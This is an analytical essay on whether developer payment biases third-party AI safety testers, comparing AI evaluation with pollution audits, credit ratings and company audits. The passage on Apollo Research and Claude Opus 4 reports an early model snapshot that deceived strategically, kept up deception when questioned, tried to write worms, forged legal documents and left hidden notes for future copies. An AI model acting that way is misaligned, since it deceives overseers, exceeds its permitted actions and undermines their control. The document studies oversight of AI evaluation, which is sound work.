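Leading developers average about two months between models, according to a release tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite. A firm that tests every new model is therefore up for renewal, formally or not, several times a year. The firm may also have trouble selling some of its skills elsewhere. A team that has spent months learning to beat one company's classifiers knows a lot that no other customer needs, and its contract may forbid it to share that knowledge.

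The usual reply is that fees such as those OpenAI pays do not depend on the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a minimum condition for independence. A flat fee removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, a bonus for a clean report. But it covers only the current job, and the developer decides whether to hire the firm again after reading the results.

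Brundage and colleagues point out that testers also depend on good relations with the developer for access to future models, which may pressure them to avoid findings that could damage those relations. Unpaid testers would face the same pressure. Some of the influence that people attribute to payment therefore comes from the developer's control over access, and would remain if someone else paid.

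### Whether the client can go elsewhere

Good testers are scarce, and a seller in that position can normally risk displeasing a buyer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff for evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Outside organisations could not have met the demand if every developer had wanted the deepest kind of audit.

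But a developer can also respond to a shortage of testers by buying less outside testing and leaving more to its own staff. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, but only if they can find qualified assessors, so a shortage may excuse them. Scarcity probably helps testers negotiate fees more than it helps them report unfavorable findings.

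A better objection is that a tester with several competing clients can survive losing one. This objection is strongest if the clients want different things. If they all prefer mild reports, a firm that loses one client for being too harsh will face the same preference from the next client.

### What outsiders can check

Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Readers therefore have no settled standard for judging a test. Brundage and colleagues write that confidential contracts and missing details of method make it nearly impossible for anyone else to verify the results. Independent researchers are the most likely to catch a weak test, but Adan and colleagues warn that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

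A testing firm's need to protect its reputation works against this pressure. Customers hire such a firm mainly because they believe it is good at finding faults, and it could lose years of business after one embarrassing miss. Gray Swan uses its work for developers to win corporate customers, so it could lose much more than a testing fee.

Concern for its reputation gives a firm much more reason to be rigorous in some tests than in others. Once a model is on sale, thousands of strangers attack it, and if one of them breaks a supposedly robust safeguard on the first day, people will ask who tested it. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an early checkpoint or an internal-only model. Even with a public model, a later jailbreak does not prove that the earlier test was lenient. The firm can reply, often truthfully, that the attack was new, and readers cannot tell from a clean report whether the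 search was lenient or unlucky.

### When a developer wants bad news

The strongest objection to the argument is that developers want to find faults while they are still cheap to fix, so a developer that dropped testers for finding them would be wasting its money.

How far this holds depends on who would bear the harm. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 1983 economic analysis in which Steven Shavell argued that parties engaged in risky activities know more about the risks than others do but may still invest too little in understanding or reducing them. A developer loses customers if its model leaks their data, but it bears only a small part of the harm if the model helps someone start an epidemic. Developers may therefore be least willing to hear bad news about the rare, severe harms that much outside testing covers.

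Timing also affects how welcome a finding is. A security engineer who hears about a fault three months before launch has useful work to do. The manager responsible for the launch date may find the same fault very unwelcome a week before launch, especially if fixing it would take months of retraining. Whether the engineer or the manager chooses the tester will influence what the tester thinks the client wants.

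In a capability evaluation, a tester that wanted to please the developer would have to guess which result the developer preferred. A high score on hacking tasks may help sell a model to security companies, but it may also trigger expensive safeguards, as the "Critical" rating for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. The argument applies more clearly to tests of safeguards and of a model's behaviour, where the developer nearly always prefers a reassuring result.

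### Where leniency could enter

Developers and testers could affect what readers learn at five points, which run here from the hardest to detect to the easiest.

The developer chooses which firm to hire. Suppose two honest firms read the same 100 borderline transcripts, and one calls 30 of them serious while the other calls 15 serious. The developer finds the second firm more practical and hires it for the next three models. The published results improve, although neither firm has changed its judgement. Only someone who knew about the rejected firm could notice. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

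Readers can see a report's scope but have to work out for themselves what is missing. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. Tests of safeguards often checked whether a system resisted attack, but not whether the company would notice someone who spread a harmful project over several accounts. The researchers knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

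Payment may not have caused these gaps. Abuse across several accounts is hard to test because a tester who gets special treatment from the developer no longer resembles an ordinary suspicious customer. But a firm that hopes to be hired again has little reason to push for a difficult test that the client didn't ask for.

Grading is easier to check, because a reader with the transcripts can grade them again. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 20 clear successes and 40 doubtful ones. The attack success rate is 2% if the grader rejects all the doubtful cases and 6% if the grader accepts them. Each decision may be defensible on its own, and a reader with only the final rate cannot tell how the doubtful cases were graded.

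Anyone reading a report can question how its conclusion is worded. Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra included a warning about real systems and a reassurance that fully hardened targets had held. A firm could put either statement first and be accurate. Money is one possible reason to choose the milder one. Another is fear of legal trouble, which Charnock and colleagues note can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

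Withholding a result carries the greatest risk of exposure, because the finding is definite and recorded, and several people know about it. The developer is usually the one who withholds it, under the contract, but the tester can make this easier by conceding early. A source told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk, and that this has led to arguments and redactions. A firm that hopes to have its contract renewed may agree to cut a paragraph to avoid another argument.

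All of this can happen without dishonesty. Kalkar and colleagues draw on research into expert judgement which suggests that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even when they do not intend to favour anyone. Forensic scientists have had to develop safeguards for this reason. The person grading the transcripts may never think about the contract, but may have learned what a reasonable report looks like from the reports that went smoothly.

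### An illustrative sum

In a hypothetical case, a firm does $2 million of work for a developer and expects a 90% chance of renewal after a soft report and 70% after a harsh one. A harsh report therefore lowers its expected income by $0.4 million, which is 20% of $2 million.

A soft report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $6 million in lost business. The expected loss is $0.3 million, so the firm does better by $0.1 million with a soft report than with a harsh one. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected loss is $0.6 million, and the firm does better by $0.2 million with a harsh report.

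Let R be the value of the contract, d the fall in the chance of renewal after a harsh report, L the loss from exposure and q the chance of exposure. A soft report is profitable when d × R is greater than q × L, or when q is below d × R / L. In the example, that threshold is 0.4 / 6, or about 6.7%. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Expected cost of a harsh report | Loss if exposed | A soft report pays if the chance of exposure is below |
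|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.4 million | $6 million | 6.7% |
| Only half of the $2 million is profit, and the firm can avoid the other costs | $0.2 million | $6 million | 3.3% |
| Renewal brings three years of work at $2 million a year | $1.2 million | $6 million | 20% |
| The whole firm is worth $3 million, so its owners can lose no more | $0.4 million | $3 million | 13.3% |

Developers' purchasing records could show how often they renewed testers' contracts after good and bad results, though a developer may also drop a firm for ordinary reasons such as price, which would complicate the comparison. The value of the contract should include any other sales that depend on it, such as those to companies impressed by a mention in a system card. The loss from exposure depends on how many other clients would leave and whether anyone could sue.

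The chance of exposure depends on whether the public can use the model, how much of the method and data the tester publishes, and whether its staff are free to speak. It also depends on whether others are examining the same model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that overlapping audits are more likely to catch risks before they cause harm. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to embed several organisations and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ. A firm that knows a second firm will report on the same safeguard has to consider how the two reports will compare.

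This check is weaker if the testers think alike or know each other well. Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that many evaluators share social networks and schools of thought with developers' employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar ties between evaluators. One of its examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser at Transluce. Such ties are normal in a small field and do not show that anyone has been lenient with a colleague, but they may make testers less likely to embarrass one another publicly.

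The developer has the logs and a strong reason to catch a tester that exaggerates a fault, but nobody in the transaction has an equal reason to catch one that understates it. Even a firm that cared only about avoiding public mistakes might therefore lean towards mild conclusions.

The chance of exposure also varies among the five routes. With the original figures, if leaving a risk out of scope had a 1% chance of exposure, it would cost the firm an expected $0.06 million, far less than the $0.4 million at stake in the renewal. If hiding a result had a 20% chance, it would cost an expected $1.2 million. A firm that followed its interests would seldom hide a result but might often accept a narrow scope. The argument is therefore hard to refute, because an absence of scandals is about as consistent with it as with a healthy market.

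### Paying for each fault

In private diagnosis, a developer can reverse the incentive by paying for faults. Gray Swan rewards contestants for successful attacks, and a developer could pay a testing firm on the same basis. The firm would then gain by reporting trivial faults, counting one fault as several or exaggerating how severe a fault is. But the developer would have a reason to challenge such reports, because it pays for each fault, and it could check them by trying to reproduce the faults.

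Kalkar and colleagues would forbid bonuses for favourable results and for finding more failures. This rule makes sense for public assurance. For diagnosis, paying per fault seems harmless as long as nobody later presents the number of faults as a measure of how safe the model is. Its main drawback is that it gives testers no reason to confirm that a dull part of the system works.

### Firms that also sell defences

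Frightening test results could help Gray Swan, Irregular and Apollo sell their defensive products. The wish to alarm buyers might seem to cancel out the wish to please developers, leaving such a firm roughly neutral.

The two pressures can, however, affect different claims. A firm could report that prompt injection threatens every company that uses AI agents, which helps it sell filters, and also that its client's model resists prompt injection better than most, which pleases the client. Both findings may be true, as Gray Swan's results for Claude suggest. Readers still have reason to check whether the firm exaggerated the general threat or was lenient toward the named client.

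When an evaluator also sells defences to the developer it tests, finding a fault creates demand for the defence, and later finding that the defence is useless would embarrass the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues therefore say evaluators should not sell remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. They base this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Such a rule would not stop Gray Swan from selling its Cygnal filter to a bank that had read Gray Swan's alarming results about another company's model.

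People who call for more auditing can have a similar interest. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the White House Accord's provisions for outside assessment in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). A note with the article discloses that her firm sells the kind of assurance she discusses. This interest doesn't make her criticism wrong, and the disclosure lets readers take it into account.

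### One client or ten

A firm whose only client is a developer has little to lose from exposure, because that client may not mind a soft report. Suppose exposure would cost the firm $1 million in future business, and $0.4 million is at stake in the renewal. A soft report is then profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. The original example is closer to a firm with ten clients that pay $2 million each, three of which would leave after a scandal.

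A testing firm with ten clients faces a different problem if they are all developers who talk to each other. Suppose a harsh report on one also lowers the chance of renewal by two percentage points at each of the other nine. That adds $0.36 million to the cost of a harsh report and raises the threshold from 6.7% to about 12.7%. The other nine might instead admire a tough tester, which would lower the threshold. A mixture of clients is safer than a large number of similar ones. Insurers, for example, lose money when someone understates a risk, so a firm that also works for them has a customer who wants accuracy.

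Developers' fear of leaks may push testers towards having one client at a time. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about embedded staff carrying proprietary information to rivals, and that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another simultaneously. A firm could keep separate teams if this applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole firms, a specialist firm could embed staff at only one developer at a time.

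A large firm could bear that restriction more easily. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a global consultancy that could easily do without one assessment fee. But consultancies also earn money by helping other companies adopt AI. If Accenture earns much more from work with Anthropic's products than from the assessment, that income gives it a stronger reason to keep Anthropic happy than the fee does.

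## What paid inspection did in other industries

Factories, bond issuers and listed companies have chosen and paid their own inspectors for decades, and economists have measured how this affects the inspectors' reports. The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which some factories stopped choosing and paying their pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

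### The pollution trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater. The firm sends its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The High Court, which created the scheme, tried to guard against conflicts of interest. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

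Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. They moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds of a repeat check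 but not where it would happen.

In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineering colleges also checked plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat checks found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a figure would have good reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking suspiciously low.

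The table covers all the pollutants together. Its percentages are shares of readings, worked out from the trial's published estimates.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For fine particles, its auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

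Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant that had hired it. That difference cannot be due to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower on average under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants that hired their own auditors enlarged the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It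 threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

### What the trial can't separate

The researchers changed four things at the same plants, and the fee also nearly doubled, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the change of payer. The trial is therefore not proof, as some take it to be, that inspectors become honest when someone else pays them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor, even with a central pool. If the fee had risen but nobody had repeated the checks, auditors could have kept the extra money, or passed some back to the plant, and gone on inventing readings.

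Gujarat offers some evidence on the separate parts of its new inspection system. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that rewarding accuracy helped, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because the researchers introduced the pay for everyone in the group at the same time. A proposal that cites Gujarat to support pooled funding for AI evaluations should therefore also budget for repeat checks.

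The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent. The trial lasted only two years, though, and the researchers warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

*What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, looks at 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen understated pollution on average, though the shortfall was statistically clear for only seven. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more from both auditing and consulting, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired good auditors to show the regulator that they would comply. With so few firms, the difference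 in earnings could be due to chance. If the difference is real, some plants were willing to pay for a reputation for accuracy, but too few to make most auditors report honestly.

In frontier AI testing, too, the company being inspected pays the inspector, and no later event would expose a bad report. The trial needed repeat checks because the smoke was gone by the time anyone doubted a reading. AI testing could improve on this, because a developer can save a checkpoint and let another team test exactly the same model. The second team might still get a different result, because attackers vary in skill more than people running the same chemical test do.

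Other differences make it hard to apply the Gujarat figures to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, standard ways to measure it and a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off. AI testers mostly have no such limits, no certificate to lose and no regulator waiting for their reports. Gujarat's factories bought audits because a court required them, while most AI developers buy tests voluntarily, partly to find faults. The 29-point gap is therefore no guide to how often AI testers mislead readers. The behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems is more relevant, since it suggests that a tester's good record under one set of terms may not carry over to another.

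### When Standard & Poor's started charging issuers

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, from AAA downwards. Agencies once charged the investors who read the ratings, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. One explanation, relayed in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. AI testers would also find it hard to charge readers, because anyone can read a published report.

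Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. A general improvement in the economy should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why the difference disappeared.

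The average increase was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had weaker credit. A change in S&P's methods alone would not obviously explain why the increase was limited to those bonds.

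This comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of payment, although it concerns one switch by one agency half a century ago. It also shows only that the ratings rose, and S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. It suggests this was because a contract with the issuer gave the agency better access to private information.

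Both results could be right. An agency might learn more from a paying client and also give it the benefit of the doubt. AI testers face the same trade-off, since developers often give hired testers access that outsiders don't get. But testers can get access without being paid, as in OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, so they could in principle get the information without the fee.

Changing who pays can also change whom the inspector wants to please. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a draft paper (Fazeli, 2020), found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors wanted those bonds but faced rules that made low-rated bonds costly to hold, so they benefited from generous ratings too. An insurer or government that paid for AI tests might likewise prefer a particular result.

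### Competition between rating agencies

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when issuers had a third large agency to choose from. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare Moody's and S&P's ratings where competition from Fitch was strong with those where it was weak.

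Where Fitch had a larger share of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was small, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where its share was large.

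Becker and Milbourn think that competition gave the agencies less reason to protect their reputations. A reputation for accuracy is worth the future profit it brings, and a new competitor reduces that profit. In the earlier calculation for testing firms, a new competitor would reduce what a firm loses if a soft report is exposed, so soft reports would be profitable more often.

Fitch chose where to expand, so something else about those industries might have caused the pattern. But the researchers found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Companies' accounts also predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries do not seem to have become harder to judge. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using the same measure of competition. The American evidence as a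 whole remains ambiguous. In a study of a broad set of international companies, however, Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and their colleagues found that global agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power, according to a summary from HKUST (2023), Hung and Wang's university in Hong Kong.

The effect of competition also depends on the market. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which a second agency's entry improved ratings of insurance companies. They also cite work in which competition improved the work of share analysts, whose readers pay them indirectly and can soon check their forecasts. AI testing has few established firms, so another good one might improve it. But AI testing looks more like bond ratings than share analysis, because developers choose and pay the testing firms and readers often can't check the results.

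An AI developer can prevent outside testing of an unreleased model by refusing permission, a power that companies issuing ordinary bonds don't have over rating agencies. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't prevent an unfavourable rating by refusing to hire them. Issuers of more complex products, such as bundles of mortgages, have a power similar to the developer's because they can withhold the information that an agency needs.

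### Reputation, other income and owners

There is also evidence that concern for reputation can restrain credit rating agencies that issuers pay. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes a study of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015 by Bonsall, Muller and colleagues. They examined the part of each rating based on the agency's judgment rather than on verifiable financial results. This judgment was more accurate for riskier companies, where a mistake would be more noticeable, and agencies were much less likely to misjudge companies that later went bankrupt. This supports the earlier suggestion that AI testers will take more care over a public model than over an internal checkpoint.

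Income from other services seems to have the opposite effect. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied India, where credit rating agencies had to disclose their other work for the companies they rated. An agency that sold such services to a company rated it higher than agencies that did not. In their working paper, the difference was 0.3 notches (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A+ to A). Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and both effects grew with the amount paid. The higher default rate makes it hard to argue that the agencies gave better ratings because they had learned good news about their clients.

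The Indian result is a good reason to disclose an AI developer's whole relationship with its evaluator, not only the testing fee, though it doesn't show how large the effect would be when the developer buys other services from the evaluator.

Ownership may matter as well. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which the two investors had important holdings more favourably than S&P did, and the gap was wider when the holdings were larger or older. Berkshire and Davis owned parts of both the inspector and the companies it inspected. A venture firm might similarly own shares in both an AI developer and its tester.

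Credit rating agencies have several checks that AI testers lack. They use an established scale, financial rules refer to their grades, and investors have sued them over bad ones. Researchers can also compare thousands of ratings with defaults, which are definite events, although a default may come ten or twenty years after the first rating. AI has had too few widely accepted failures for a similar comparison. If a model never causes a disaster, it may have been safe, or it may have had a flaw that the tester missed and nobody triggered.

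### Company auditors and the warnings they give

Companies pay the auditors that check their annual accounts. When an auditor seriously doubts that a client can stay in business, it adds a going-concern warning to its report. These warnings can alarm lenders and suppliers, so an auditor that wanted to please a struggling client might leave one out.

Many audit firms also sell the same clients tax advice, consulting and other services. Starting in 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission required most public companies to disclose such purchases from their auditors (*Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*). Researchers could then test whether the extra income made auditors less willing to report problems.

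DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no statistically significant link between an auditor's likelihood of issuing a going-concern warning and its fees for other services, its audit fees or its total fees. The result held when they looked only at unexpectedly high fees and when they allowed for the possibility that fees and warnings influenced each other. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* likewise reports no significant relationship between warnings and fees for other services. It covers 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, a useful sample because all of them did eventually fail.

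This is the best evidence against the simple view that payment determines an inspector's findings. An auditor that misses a bankruptcy can lose other clients and face lawsuits, which may cost more than any one client's fees. However, *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that measures such as going-concern warnings are too weak to detect damage to audit quality. An auditor might issue the warning and still be lenient about how the client valued its stock or recorded its sales.

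In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned higher fees for other services were less likely to issue going-concern warnings to distressed clients. The extra fees may have made them lenient. But auditors have long argued that providing other services teaches them about a client. If so, these auditors may have had better reasons to expect their clients to survive.

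These studies test whether higher fees, or fees for other services, change an auditor's report. None compares auditors paid by their clients with auditors paid by someone else. If being hired by the client made every auditor slightly lenient regardless of the fee, all of these studies could fail to detect it. DeFond and colleagues' result is therefore reassuring about large fees, but much less reassuring about letting clients choose and pay their auditors.

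#### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The best-known audit failure is that of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while also selling Enron other services. Andersen lost its clients and largely went out of business the following year. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs investor-paid ratings* lists Enron among the companies that the three largest rating agencies kept at investment grade until days before bankruptcy.

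The Enron case doesn't prove that fees corrupt inspectors, though people often cite it as proof. Competitors of Enron's auditor, Andersen, were also paid by the companies they audited, so one failure can't separate the effect of payment from that of poor judgement or the client's own deceit. The case does show that the threat of ruin may not keep an audit firm careful. The partners who look after a valuable client may worry more about losing it next year than about a scandal that might never come.

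The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited auditors' other services and created a body to oversee their work. Three former heads of the SEC, the American markets regulator, supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors in any market.

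#### How AI testers compare with company auditors

Like AI testers, company auditors rely on repeat business, but they work to detailed accounting standards, need a licence, and answer to investors who can sue and to a regulator that reviews their work. If those pressures explain why DeFond and colleagues found no effect of fees, the finding is less reassuring about AI testers.

Auditing is also a better comparison for evaluations meant to give the public assurance than for private ones meant to find problems, because companies don't hire auditors hoping for a going-concern warning.

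Nobody can yet repeat DeFond and colleagues' study with system cards, because developers do not publish what they pay each tester. A researcher would also need an equivalent of bankruptcy, such as a list of models that later failed in ways the tester was asked to look for and should have caught.

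## What the published record of AI testing shows

A fair comparison of paid and unpaid testers would give both the same model, tasks and amount of time. Nobody seems to have published one for frontier models, so the evidence from AI itself consists of one broad survey of published findings and a handful of individual cases.

Unfavourable findings may also leave no public record. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes several levels of disclosure for an outside assessment, and at the lowest the public never learns that the assessment took place. Suppose developers commission 50 tests and 10 go badly. If all 40 good results are published but only two of the bad ones, a reader will count 42 results and calculate a failure rate of about 5%, when the actual rate was 20%.

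Some developers publish the results of outside tests without publishing what the testers wrote. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared what eight companies had disclosed about outside testing of their leading models. Google DeepMind says it pays its evaluators for their time, but it does not name them. The evaluators choose their own methods and hand over their analyses and raw data, and the company's experts rate how serious the harms are and write internal reports. Readers cannot tell whether the evaluators agreed with those ratings. xAI also reported commissioning outside tests but did not name the testers, and the institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

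Unpaid testers are an imperfect control group for judging the effect of payment, because they also need access from developers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". If unpaid testers go easy on a developer to keep their access, and paid testers go equally easy to keep their contracts, comparing the two groups will make payment look harmless. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers and subject to a usage limit. They might find little simply because they ran out of time.

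### How companies responded to published findings

The largest survey is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse. Each adverse finding was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks.

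The researchers then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

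The 86% is best read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because engineers fix many faults before a launch without announcing who found them, and these fixes count as no response. Customers and regulators can't see these fixes either, so the figure is a fair measure of how little outsiders can verify.

The published record shows much less about the effects of payment. The headline figures pool all findings regardless of who funded the work, and the sample could not include reports that developers blocked. A developer might fix a fault faster if it had paid someone to find it, or it might treat a critic's published finding as more urgent. Sorting the 211 adverse findings by who paid for each would be an easy way to start finding out.

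### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

One of the harshest published reports by an outside tester came from work the developer had commissioned. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic "contracted with" Apollo Research to examine an early snapshot for sabotage. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". The snapshot used strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. It tried to write computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

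Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Even so, it advised against deploying the snapshot publicly or inside Anthropic, and Anthropic published that advice in the system card.

In the same passage, Anthropic called the increase in this behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning" and said its own tests had found much the same. It attributed most of the behaviour to a known fault. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular use. Anthropic later discovered that it had accidentally left the only dataset containing such prompts out of the training, but doubted that this was the whole cause. It made several changes to the training before release.

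This case counts against the simplest theory of capture, in which a hired tester writes what the client wants to read and the client suppresses anything else. Apollo's advice was very unwelcome. But it was fairly easy for Anthropic to be candid, because the fault was in a snapshot that no customer could use, Anthropic had already seen the fault, and the card could describe both the problem and the fix. An equally harsh verdict on the finished model, a few days before launch, would have been a much harder test of both companies.

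Anthropic had no results from Apollo's scenarios on the finished version of Opus 4. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, and concluded from them that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. Readers therefore have only Anthropic's account of the fix for the fault Apollo reported. This case also might not count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition, because Anthropic described a fix without crediting Apollo for prompting it.

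The harsh report didn't end Apollo's relationship with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute lists Apollo as a tester of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later in 2025. That is encouraging, but even if a harsh report cut a tester's chance of renewal from 90% to 70%, the tester would still usually be hired again.

#### Whether Anthropic paid

Anthropic very probably paid Apollo, though neither company has published a fee. Anthropic's wording doesn't establish payment, because a contract may cover only confidentiality and access. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives stronger evidence. It states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, and refuses work where payment depends on the outcome. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations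 it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. Apollo published these norms in November 2025, some months after the Opus 4 tests, so they may not exactly describe its practice at the time.

Apollo also had charitable funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for its general support, and Apollo was still a nonprofit project at the time of the Opus 4 tests. A tester in that position has less to lose from offending a client than a company that lives on fees, so Apollo's conduct is weak evidence of how such a company would behave.

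### Irregular and METR on GPT-5

Nine outside organisations, including METR and Irregular, tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, but they were answering different questions, so their results cannot be compared directly.

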